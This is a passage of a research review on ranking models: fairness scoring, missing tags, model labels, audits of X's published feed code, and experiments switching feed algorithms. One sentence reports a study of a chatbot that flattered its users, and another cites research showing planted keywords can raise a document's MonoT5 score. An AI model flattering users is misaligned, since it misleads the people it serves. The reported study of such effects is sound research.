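| Run | Relevance | Fairness (AWRF) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tmt5 (winner) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
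| UoGRelvOnlyT1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| ans_bm25 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| FRT_attention | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| rmit_cidda_ir_2 (last) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Fairness varied much less than relevance, from 0.44 to 0.52 across all 27 runs. The name of the run with the highest fairness score suggests that it ranked by relevance alone. Judging by the run names and the organisers' summary of methods, one team re-ranked a BM25 list towards the target in three ways. Two of these runs scored slightly higher on fairness than the plain BM25 run in the table, and one scored lower. Chen and Fang (NIST *Proceedings*, 2022) trained re-rankers specifically to improve AWRF. Their BM25 run scored 0.4719, and the four re-ranked versions scored between 0.4718 and 0.4723.

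The scoring explains much of the stalemate, so the results don't show that re-ranking for fairness fails. The organisers wanted fairness across all their fields at once, so they made a separate cell for every combination of values, such as articles about Western Africa with mostly French sources, a female subject and few page views. The two region fields alone have 21 values each, counting "unknown", and so make 441 cells. All the fields together make over 11 million, more than the number of articles in the collection. No list of 500 articles can come close to a target spread over that many cells.

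Scores are far higher on single fields. The winner's combined score for the topic's region was 0.645. Dividing that by its relevance gives a fairness of roughly 0.89, compared with 0.50 for all fields together. The models that Samuel and colleagues tested show the same pattern. Rank1, with near-perfect relevance, scored 0.83 on the topic's region and 0.97 on the first letter of the title, but 0.35 on all fields combined.

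The previous year's results also suggest that re-ranking can do more when it has fewer groups to balance. In 2021, Ekstrand and colleagues scored fairness only by continent and gender. The best run reached a fairness of 0.83, against 0.66 for a run that apparently ranked by relevance alone, and its relevance was almost as high (0.207 against 0.212). Some teams merged several rankings, which can add new candidates, so reordering may not explain the whole gain. The lists were also 1,000 articles long, so much of the improvement in a list's score may come from positions that few readers would reach.

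A single list has to put one of two equally relevant articles first. For a second task in 2022, the organisers instead asked for 100 rankings of 20 articles per query and measured exposure across all of them. A system could put the Kenyan surgeon first in some rankings and the French one first in others. The best run, from a team that chose among a pool of different rankings, had a loss of 1.12 (lower is better), while a run whose name marks it as relevance-only had 2.22.

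However, rotation makes a ranking harder for users to check. Two people who compare screens would see different orders for the same query and couldn't tell whether the cause was rotation, personalisation or a fault.

### Articles with no known region

Filters and fairness buttons both rely on tags, and many articles have none. The organisers' data contain 3,773,443 pairs of an article and a topic region. Some articles have several regions, so at most 3.77 million of the 6.46 million articles have a region tag, and at least about 42% have none. A region filter hides all the untagged articles, whichever region the user picks.

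A region filter hides articles with no known region. This is often right, since an article about a theorem has no region. But the filter also hides a biography of a Kenyan surgeon if nobody has entered a country for her in Wikidata. Filtering before retrieval doesn't help, because it uses the same tags. A page could offer an option to "include articles with no known region", or show how many articles the filter has hidden.

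Filtering by the region of an article's sources is also difficult, because the filter needs a rule for articles with mixed sources. For one article in the data, the region is unknown for 71% of the sources, and about 20% are from Northern America. If a filter required a majority of sources from one region, this article wouldn't appear under any region. If one source were enough, it would appear under several. People can't always identify a source's region by looking at it. The organisers had assessors label 15,000 more sources, and the assessors found the work difficult.

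Missing tags can also inflate a fairness score. In the single-list task, an article whose fields were all unknown counted towards no group. Under that rule, a page with one European article, one Asian article and eight untagged ones would count as evenly split between Europe and Asia.

Software can guess the missing tags, but the guesses distort the totals. Jänich found that standard classifiers identified an article's region correctly about 80% of the time. If a classifier recognises 80% of African articles and wrongly labels 5% of the others as African, then in a list of 100 with four African articles, it would on average find 3.2 of the four and add 4.8 false ones, doubling the count to 8.

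If the error rates are known, a correction is simple:

true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, which is right. But error rates measured on the whole collection may not hold for the results of one query. A classifier might do worse on surgeons than on football clubs, for example. To address this, Jänich ran the same query on a set of articles with known regions and measured the errors there, which gave more accurate estimates than counting the predicted labels.

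The correction gives totals but doesn't improve the labels on individual articles, so it can't support a filter, which has to decide about each article separately. It could support a line such as "about 4 of these 100 articles are African", which would help someone audit the list.

### Who chooses the target?

None of the experiments in this section tested whether users can choose a target sensibly. The TREC organisers set their own targets, Jänich chose equal shares, and Rezk and colleagues gave people one button without publishing its rule. Users of the MovieLens popularity control could compare each new list with their own taste. Someone asked to set Africa's share of a results page can't judge it that way, and even the TREC organisers, who had the whole collection, couldn't say what the right share would be.

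A page that lets users choose a target could describe each option in words, such as "in proportion to world population" or "in proportion to the relevant articles", and show how many places each region would get under it before the user commits. In the example above, the first option would guarantee Asia seven places and the second would guarantee it two. People might well disagree about which is fair, but they would know what each option does, which they couldn't learn from a button marked only "fairness".

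## Does naming the ranking model help people judge it?

A model label can be a plain description of how the model works, such as "AI-Powered Ranking", which the Glasgow search page used for MonoT5. It can also be a brand or product name, such as "Google", which identifies who made the ranking but not how it works. The third kind is a technical record, which gives the model's exact name and version, the date, what its developers trained it to predict and the data they used.

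A description may be enough for someone choosing between two lists, but someone investigating a fault needs a record of which model produced the ranking. For example, Rezk and colleagues cite research showing that MonoT5 can score a document higher if somebody has planted certain keywords in it. An auditor who sees the name "MonoT5" can look up this weakness and test for it, but "AI-Powered Ranking" could refer to many models with different weaknesses.

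The trouble is that a label may also change what people think of the results.

### Identical results under four names

*Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results*, a study from the 2000s by Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, tested whether a search engine's brand affects how people judge its results. They copied Google's first page of results for four queries, including "camping mexico" and "laser removal", and showed the same results under the logos of Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and an unknown search engine they had built. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 25, each saw every query once and every logo once, and judged how relevant the results were.

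Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009), in *Brand and its Effect on User Perception of Search Engine Performance*, analysed the same experiment in more detail and scored the links separately from the pages behind them.

| Logo | Relevance score, 2007 analysis | Rating of links, 2009 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Google | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| MSN | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Unknown engine | 0.32 | 0.44 |

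The order of the engines depends on how the researchers did the scoring. The unknown engine came last in the 2007 analysis, which emphasised the 25% spread between the top and bottom scores, but tied for second in the later one. The 2009 differences in link ratings were only marginally significant (p = 0.071) and disappeared when the researchers left out adverts. The logo had no significant effect on ratings of the pages themselves. Individual scores also come from very few people. Google's logo scored 0.69 for "manufactured home" and 0.25 for "laser removal", each based on only eight people.

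The logo had a clearer effect on how many links people examined. They examined 123 under Yahoo's logo and between 84 and 100 under each of the other three (p = 0.022), although the paper's tables give different orders for those three. Familiarity doesn't explain Yahoo's lead, since 31 of the 32 people regularly used Google and only 10 used Yahoo.

Jansen and colleagues also report that people examined fewer links from the two less popular engines but picked better ones. With Google and Yahoo, people seemed to rely more on the engine's ranking. The sample is too small to settle this, but the pattern fits the Glasgow finding that people checked less once they trusted the model.

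### What the word "AI" changes

Newer experiments have mostly tested the labels "AI", "algorithm" and "human" on individual recommendations or pieces of advice. None labelled the model that ranked a page of search results, so they are indirect evidence.

Whether people prefer a recommendation from AI depends on the setting. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people chose between recommendations from a human and an algorithm, having been told that both were equally accurate on average. They picked the algorithm in 66% of choices, and in 73% when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. *AI recommendation vs. crowdsourced recommendation vs. travel expert recommendation* (Park and Son, 2025) tested adverts for travel destinations. People liked the adverts best when the adverts credited an expert, but they preferred AI recommendations for business trips and crowdsourced ones for romantic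 trips. The study measured how much people liked the adverts, not where they would have gone.

An experiment's definition of "no label" can also change its conclusion. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged comments for logical fallacies and rated how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label on the comment | Average trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.52 to 3.86 |
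| Human + AI | 3.39 | 3.21 to 3.56 |
| AI + human | 3.06 | 2.88 to 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.76 to 3.10 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.65 to 3.01 |

People trusted comments labelled "human" 0.76 points more than comments labelled "AI". The gap arose because the "human" label raised trust, since people trusted unlabelled comments no more than those labelled "AI".

Labels can also affect trust without much affecting how people use advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above conversations with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI did not significantly change opinions of it. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly plots data from a 2022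 experiment in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether equivalent advice was labelled human or AI.

An AI label on an item is different from an AI label on the model that ranked it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that warning labels on posts with AI-made images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted even true headlines with this label, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Readers may confuse the two kinds of label. For example, some may see "AI-powered" above a list of human-written articles on a search page and think that AI wrote the articles. A label like "AI chose the order of these articles; people wrote them" would avoid this.

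Labelling only some items can also mislead people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in false claims paired with those images. But people also became more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims paired with labelled ones.

### Judging first, naming afterwards

If a label changes people's opinion of a list, it is hard to tell from an audit that shows the label whether they are judging the list or the name. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* changed only the named source of some security advice, from a human to an AI. It acknowledges that people may have reacted to the label itself or to what they assumed about the source's quality, transparency or accountability, and that the study couldn't separate the two. The Glasgow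 labels weren't neutral either, since "Generic Keyword Search" sounds like the more basic product.

For this reason, some researchers hide the names. In one established method for comparing search engines, people see two unlabelled lists side by side in random order and choose the better one or say there is no difference. The MovieLens researchers gave their ranking models code names.

Hiding the model's name prevents auditors who know its weaknesses from using that knowledge. A simple solution is to ask people for a judgement first, then show the label and ask whether they want to change it. Any change measures the effect of the label, and the first judgement remains usable. An everyday search page can't ask for ratings first, but it could put the technical record behind a link below the results, where it would be less likely to influence a first impression.

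Researchers can also test the effect of a label by attaching a wrong one to the same content. If people then judge the content differently, the label must be the cause. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) used financial advice in three styles, from an AI, an expert and an online community. Some people saw correct labels, some saw none, and some saw wrong ones, such as an "Expert" label on the AI's advice.

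A label might also help more if it reported how well the model performs. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) did this in a lie-detection task. Before making their final guess, some participants saw how accurate the AI adviser had been, for example that it had been right in one of five cases, or 20%. Such a figure needs careful wording, because an adviser that is right in one of five cases could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 1% to 72%. A single score is even harder to give for a ranking model. BM25 scored 0.09 for "famous doctor" and 0.80 for "Tylenol", so an average would describe neither search well.

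Companies may also have a reason to keep labels short. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study of detailed news disclosures about AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers preferred the detail and checked sources more often, but they reported less trust and took out fewer subscriptions.

### What someone needs to repeat a result

Suppose a user reports on Monday that a search for "famous doctor" returned ten European men. An engineer runs the same search on Thursday and gets a more varied list. Someone may have fixed the fault, the model may have changed, Wikipedia may have gained new articles, or the user may have had a filter on. To find out which, the engineer needs a record of the original search.

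| What to record | On the Glasgow page | What could otherwise explain a different list |
|---|---|---|
| Query and time | "famous doctor", with the date | A spelling difference or a later update |
| Collection | The Wikipedia snapshot from TREC | New or deleted articles |
| Candidate set | BM25's top 100 | A longer or shorter set, or another search method |
| Model and version | MonoT5, with the exact trained copy | A retrained model under the same name |
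| Objective and data | Predict relevance, learned from about 500,000 pairs of queries and passages | A change in what the model rewards |
| Settings | Filters and auto-fairness | A user's choice or personalisation |

Both Glasgow models were deterministic, so the same input always gives the same list. Anyone with this record, the snapshot and the software could repeat the search exactly. They wouldn't need the objective or the data for that, but these can help explain why a list lacks variety.

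A social media feed is harder to reproduce because it depends on the user's history and companies change their models often. In March 2023, Elon Musk said that Twitter would update its ranking algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the public copy of that code had received only two substantive updates since its release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025. If Musk's pace held, the live system changed roughly 400 to 800 times between those two updates. A complaint about "X's algorithm" from that period could refer to any of those versions unless it gives a date or version.

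In X's September 2025 code, the main feed dropped posts older than 48 hours. In the code released in January 2026, the limit was about one day. A user whose two-day-old post vanished from the feed would need to know which version was running to work out why.

### What outsiders could check in X's published code

Twitter went much further than a label in March 2023, when it published a large part of its ranking code. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk presented the release as a way to settle suspicions of "shadow banning", or hiding someone's posts without telling them. He also promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

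They couldn't, mainly because of how the feed scores posts. A model predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and a like has a weight of 1. If a reply has a weight of 27, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.58 to A's 0.37. If a reply has a weight of 3, A ranks higher, with 0.13 to B's 0.10. The posts tie at a weight of 6. Someone who has the formula but not the weights can't tell which post ranks first.

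In 2023, Twitter published some of these weights in the documentation for companion code. According to a blog post by Solomon Messing that Bekavac and Mayer cite, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the original post responded to it in some way. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) instead gives the two values as 27 retweets and 75 retweets. The two accounts can't both be right, because if 150 likes equal 75 retweets, a retweet is worth two likes, and a reply worth 27 likes is worth 13.5 retweets, not 27. Even with the weights, outsiders lacked the model that predicts the probabilities and the data behind it.

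Bekavac and Mayer did the most thorough check of the September 2025 code, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed, traced each decision back to the data or model that produced it, and found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something X didn't publish. They also sorted the parts of the system by how much an outsider can see.

| What the code shows | Example |
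|---|---|
| The rule and its values | The feed drops posts older than 48 hours |
| The rule, but not the values in use | A reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 56% of its score by default, but X can change this |
| Only a request to an outside system | Grok, X's language model, marks a post as spam |
| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

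The published code shows little about the most important decisions. It sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, and the values X uses are elsewhere. It also omits the ranking model, Grok's instructions and any definition of "spam" or "low quality".

Outsiders could still learn some useful things. Many people wanted to know whether paying for a blue checkmark increases an account's reach. It did in the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of these accounts' posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer runs those multipliers, but the model still receives the account's verification status, which may raise or lower the score by an amount outsiders can't determine. Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. Nothing in the published code uses this label to rank posts, but the system can log how many posts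 of each kind a user saw, and outsiders can't tell from the code what X does with those logs.

The release also still contained code from 2023, including 36 references to settings that the 2025 files no longer define. Someone who didn't check whether the code still runs could have mistaken these settings for hidden parts of the live system.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten version in which a model derived from Grok predicts the probabilities. Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes for developers (PPC Land, 2026). But "for security reasons", X left out the weights it had partly disclosed in 2023. Engadget also quotes researchers who pointed out that the training data and the model itself were missing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency.

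The update notes in X's documentation begin on 15 May, 16 weeks after the January release. X (2026) added a small trained model and a script that runs the whole process from fetching posts to ranking them. Outsiders can now run the process and see how it behaves, but a different model ranks people's feeds, so the results can't confirm or refute a complaint about a real feed. X's claim to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" refers to the model's inputs, and engineers still decide how much each predicted action counts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of 22 actions in the May code.

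Bekavac and Mayer recommend publishing the values in use, a description of each language model's instructions and error rates, a list of the code that actually runs, and a new version whenever the live system changes. Even with all of this published, an auditor needs a language model's stored labels as well as the model itself. Grok, for example, labels each post once and X stores the answer, but running Grok again on the same post may produce a different label.

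Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. They could test this by using the code to predict a volunteer's feed and comparing it with the real one, but they would need the production model, the weights and the volunteer's history. X could give regulators or approved researchers this access without publishing everything, which would reduce the risk that spammers use the details to manipulate the feed.

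## Does switching the ranking model change what people see, think and do?

People can learn little from X's published code about what its ranking model does to their own feed. If they can switch to a different model, they can compare the lists the two models produce without needing the code.

Some researchers let people decide whether to switch ranking models, which shows who uses the control and what they pick. Others assign a model at random, which shows how the model affects people, including those who would never have used the control.

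### Four recommenders with code names

In November 2014 the film site MovieLens launched a new version with a menu for choosing the recommendation model. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015), in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, tracked 3,005 existing users until the end of March 2015. They named the models after characters from role-playing games and gave each a very short description.

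| Name | Description on the menu | How it ranks films |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | "non-personalized" | By average rating, so everyone gets much the same list |
| Bard | "based on movie group point allocation" | By the groups of films that a user says they like |
| Warrior | "based on ratings" | By similarity to films the user rated highly |
| Wizard | "based on ratings" | By matrix factorisation, which learns 50 numerical features for each user and film from past ratings |

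The site randomly started each person on the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard and showed a notice pointing to the menu. People got the Bard only if they chose it.

Of the 3,005 users, 748 (24.9%) changed their ranking model at least once, and those who did made a median of three changes. The median is more representative than the mean because one person made 7,296 of the 11,423 changes. Only 539 people settled on a different model from the one they started with, so 82% finished the study with the model they had been randomly assigned.

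Among people who switched, the Wizard was the most common final choice, with the Warrior close behind. Far fewer chose the Bard or the Peasant.

The models produced different lists. The Peasant, Warrior and Wizard recommended an average of 53.8 different films to each person, out of a possible 72 (24 on each model's page). The Wizard predicted people's ratings most accurately and recommended the least popular films. But every model gave popularity the same 10% weight, so switching models couldn't remove that influence.

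These differences didn't explain what people chose. Ekstrand and colleagues tested whether the accuracy, popularity or variety of someone's lists predicted their final model, and none of these improved the prediction beyond knowing which model produced the list. The age of a person's account and the number of films they had rated didn't help either. This supports letting people choose, since the site couldn't have used these measures to pick the right model for them. But the result would also fit if many people chose on little evidence. Half of those who switched made their first change within ten minutes, and they typically looked at one page of films before changing again. The menu didn't let people see two lists side by side.

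The people who switched were also a minority, and they were more engaged than other users. Among users with at least a month of data, 83.4% of switchers came back a week or more later, compared with 54.5% of the others. The menu may have kept them interested, but people who like a site are also more likely to explore its menus. Either way, the preference for the Wizard comes from the more engaged users.

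The labels may also have influenced people's choices. Anyone who opened the menu learned that the Peasant was "non-personalized", so people may have rejected that idea rather than the films it recommended. The name probably put people off too, since few would pick a Peasant over a Wizard. Comparing the Wizard with the Warrior is fairer because their descriptions were identical. In an earlier study, in which people reviewed a single list of ten films, Ekstrand and colleagues had found no measurable preference between the same two models. Perhaps a preference emerges only over months of use, or perhaps people just liked the name "Wizard" more.

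*Beyond Centralization*, the 53-day trial of a diversity setting, has a similar weakness. Its 22 participants clicked slightly more often on standard recommendations than on diverse ones, but they chose when to use each setting and may have been in a different mood when they turned on the diverse one. The gap was also only 3.3 percentage points across 1,867 recommendations. If half came from each setting, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

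### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when users choose whether to switch. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated with the academics.

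People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

Over the three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation) or how much they knew about politics. A sister experiment with 23,377 people, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the number of posts users saw from politically like-minded sources and didn't change polarisation either.

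The chronological-feed experiment measured the effect on affective polarisation to within about 0.03 standard deviations either way, so it rules out a large effect but could have missed a very small one. It also changed only the participants' feeds, so their friends and the pages they followed still wrote posts for an audience that the algorithm chose. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that algorithms may shape attitudes indirectly in this way, by rewarding certain kinds of post. In the same paper, Twitter users felt warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other right after reading tweets picked by the platform's engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological timeline. That is a reaction to individual posts, though, and may not last.

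### Turning the algorithm on, and off, on X

The Meta experiment could only show what happens when people lose an algorithm they already have. In 2023 it was possible to test both losing and gaining one on X, which had an algorithmic tab, "For you", as the default and a chronological tab, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one tab or the other and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

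Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Some people in each group had to switch feeds, and the others stayed where they were. Comparing switchers with stayers in the first group measures the effect of turning the algorithm off, and the same comparison in the second group measures the effect of turning it on.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
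|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the changes from turning it off are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, so the average person who switched was to the right of about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable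 from zero.

The p-value for turning the algorithm off (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. That rules out a shift back of 0.12 standard deviations, so turning the algorithm off did not undo the effect of turning it on.

Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The results agree with Meta's on those measures. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

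### Why an off switch may come too late

Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%.

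People who saw these posts started following some of the accounts behind them. Those switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and that changed their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their "Following" tab was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than for those who had stayed.

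Switching off X's algorithmic feed does not undo the follows a user made because of it. Suppose someone joins X, keeps the default algorithmic feed, and follows five activists over the next year because their posts keep appearing. She then reads that the algorithm favours one side and switches to "Following". X stops suggesting new accounts in her feed, but she still sees posts from all five activists, newest first, because she still follows them.

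Turning off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had no effect on attitudes, possibly because participants had already followed pages and joined groups that it recommended years earlier.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and 599 recorded their feeds at the end. Turning the algorithm off showed people many more posts from news organisations, both liberal and conservative, and fewer from liberal activists, but it did not change their opinions.

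Another possible explanation is that the two groups of users already differed. People on the chronological feed in 2023 had rejected the default, and they were older, more educated and more frequent users than the rest. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who like to be in control might both pick a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithm. To settle this, researchers would have to assign feeds at random to people opening their first account.

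If the mechanism is right, when a platform offers a control matters as much as whether it offers one. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but many people will find that option after years of following recommended accounts. A platform could ask new users to choose a feed before it recommends any accounts to them. It could also list the accounts someone followed after seeing them in the algorithmic feed, with a button to unfollow each one. Gauthier and colleagues did not test either idea.

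### Replacing the algorithm with a different one

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' own algorithms, none of them chronological, on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform had picked and changed the list before it appeared on the screen. Two of the five models only reordered those items, for example by raising posts that showed curiosity or compassion. The others could replace political posts or add news from outside. The two that only reordered could promote only what the platform had already fetched, the same limit MonoT5 has when it reranks BM25's top 100.

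The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these models or to the platforms' own rankings for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants didn't know which they had. On average, the new models reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. According to Stray and colleagues, that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that growth.

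That is a small effect, about as large as the margin of error in the Meta experiment. Seven of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had registered in advance, including well-being and knowledge of the news, showed no significant change. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms but kept using them. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the mobile apps still saw the ordinary feeds there.

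Together, the feed experiments show that switching the ranking model changes what people see much more than what they think. They also suggest that an on/off switch leaves out the more useful options.

### Can people tell which recommender serves them better?

Random assignment lets researchers measure what a ranking model does, but people choosing between models in a market would have to work that out for themselves. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) used a laboratory version of a shopping site to test whether they can. The researcher knew the recommender's goal and exactly what each customer wanted, which outsiders don't know on a real site.

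The products were lotteries with prizes of $10, $5 or nothing. Participants first revealed their attitude to risk by saying how much certain money they would want in place of a 50-50 chance of $10. Then they picked one lottery from a ranked list of ten, 20 times over. For half the rounds, the model ranked the lotteries by how much this person would value them. For the other half, it also looked after an imaginary platform that had to pay the prizes:

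platform score = value to the person (from 0 to 1) − expected payout / $10

Suppose a cautious person would accept $2.50 in place of the 50-50 chance. Lottery A pays $5 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Lottery B pays either $5 or $10, with equal chances. B is better because its worst result matches A's best.

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to this person | 0.64 | 0.85 |
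| Expected payout | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Platform score | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The model that serves the person ranks B first, while the platform's model ranks A first because A is cheap to provide and the person still likes it fairly well.

The 284 Americans in the analysis noticed some difference between the models. They took the top lottery in 44.6% of rounds with the model that served their interests and in 21.3% with the platform's model, where they looked further down the list. Looking further protected them only partly, because they still chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average under the platform's model. They spent about 18 seconds on each choice under both models.

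The screen had called the models only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". After the 20 rounds, Schleef gave each person $1 to spend on raising their chance of getting the model they preferred for ten more rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average, people spent $0.14 in favour of the better model, which raises its chance to 57%.

People could have spotted the better model and still spent this little. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards the bonus. Spending the full $1 would raise the chance of getting the better model by 50 percentage points, so a $0.70 gain from that model would be worth $0.35 on average. Someone who understood both models perfectly should therefore have kept the dollar, unless they found the better list much less tiring to use.

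More worryingly, what people paid had almost no relation to how much they benefited. Their gains from the better model, the time it saved them and which model came first together explained only about 3% of the differences in payments, even after accounting for their attitude to risk. On average people favoured the better model, but they didn't seem to know how much the choice mattered to them personally. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

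Real choices would be harder in some ways, because products differ in price and features as well as risk. They might be easier in others, because people use a shopping site for years rather than ten rounds, and Schleef did not tell participants what either model was for.

### Choosing between search engines

Schleef could hide the models' names, but someone who tries a new search engine knows which one it is. When Jansen and colleagues put different logos on identical results, people examined more links under Yahoo's logo than under the others. So someone who compares two engines with their names showing is partly comparing brands.

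The comparison also depends on the query. On the Glasgow page, BM25 did far worse than MonoT5 on "famous doctor" but nearly as well on "Tylenol", so someone who searched only for "Tylenol" might see little reason to prefer either model. A fair test would need a range of searches, including difficult ones, and few people will do that before choosing an engine.

Schleef reviews two field experiments in which shopping sites changed the ranking of search results without telling anyone. On the travel site Expedia, Ursu compared people who saw hotels in a random order with people who saw them in the site's usual order. The order affected which hotels people looked at, but had no further effect on which one they bought. On the furniture site Wayfair, shoppers with a personalised ranking searched more actively and were more likely to buy something. So changing the search ranking changes what people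 look at and can change what they do. But these shoppers didn't choose their ranking, and Schleef points out that they might have searched differently if they had known about the change. Neither experiment shows whether people would pick the engine that serves them better.

### Bluesky's custom feeds

Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, has come closest to a market of ranking models. In 2023 it began letting anyone publish a "custom feed" that other users can add to their menu. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server that the feed's creator runs or rents, and the server sends back a ranked list of posts.

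Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026, created by about 42,000 people. Most feeds had almost no audience. About 44% had no likes, and the rest had a median of three. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes, and the most popular had 50,757. In 78.8% of feeds, nobody had both liked the feed and interacted with its recent posts.

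These figures understate use, because people can read a feed every day without liking it, and Bluesky doesn't publish who has added a feed to their menu. Zhou and colleagues' count of 1,319,921 "unique subscribers" may overstate it. That number matches the average likes per feed multiplied by the number of feeds, so it seems to count someone who liked ten feeds ten times. Even if every like came from a different person, those people would make up only about 4% of the 31.8 million active accounts in the data. The true share must be lower, since *Bluesky* (2024), an early analysis of the network, found that people who liked any feeds liked more than 14 on average. A fairly small group of enthusiasts seems to do most of the choosing, as at MovieLens.

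The feeds also vary less in how they rank posts than you might expect from their number. Most collect posts that contain certain words or hashtags. Of the 24 creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, one ran a personalised model, and the others relied on keywords, lists of approved accounts or both. So users mostly choose between topics, which is useful but doesn't show much about whether people can choose between two ways of ranking the same posts.

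Users of most feeds also have to guess how they work from the description and the posts, though a few tools publish the complete rules of the feeds they host. Publishing the rules would let people check whether a feed still works as promised, but it would also show spammers which words to include. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest showing examples of the posts a feed picks and the posts it leaves out.

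The creators run the feeds as unpaid hobbyists, sometimes paying for servers themselves, and have much less data than Bluesky on how people use the posts. Zhou and colleagues didn't interview people who only read the feeds, so their study can't show why so many feeds go unread.

### Simulations of a market

Three simulations model what would happen if users could move freely between recommenders. The users in all three are software, so the results follow from the rules the researchers gave the software.

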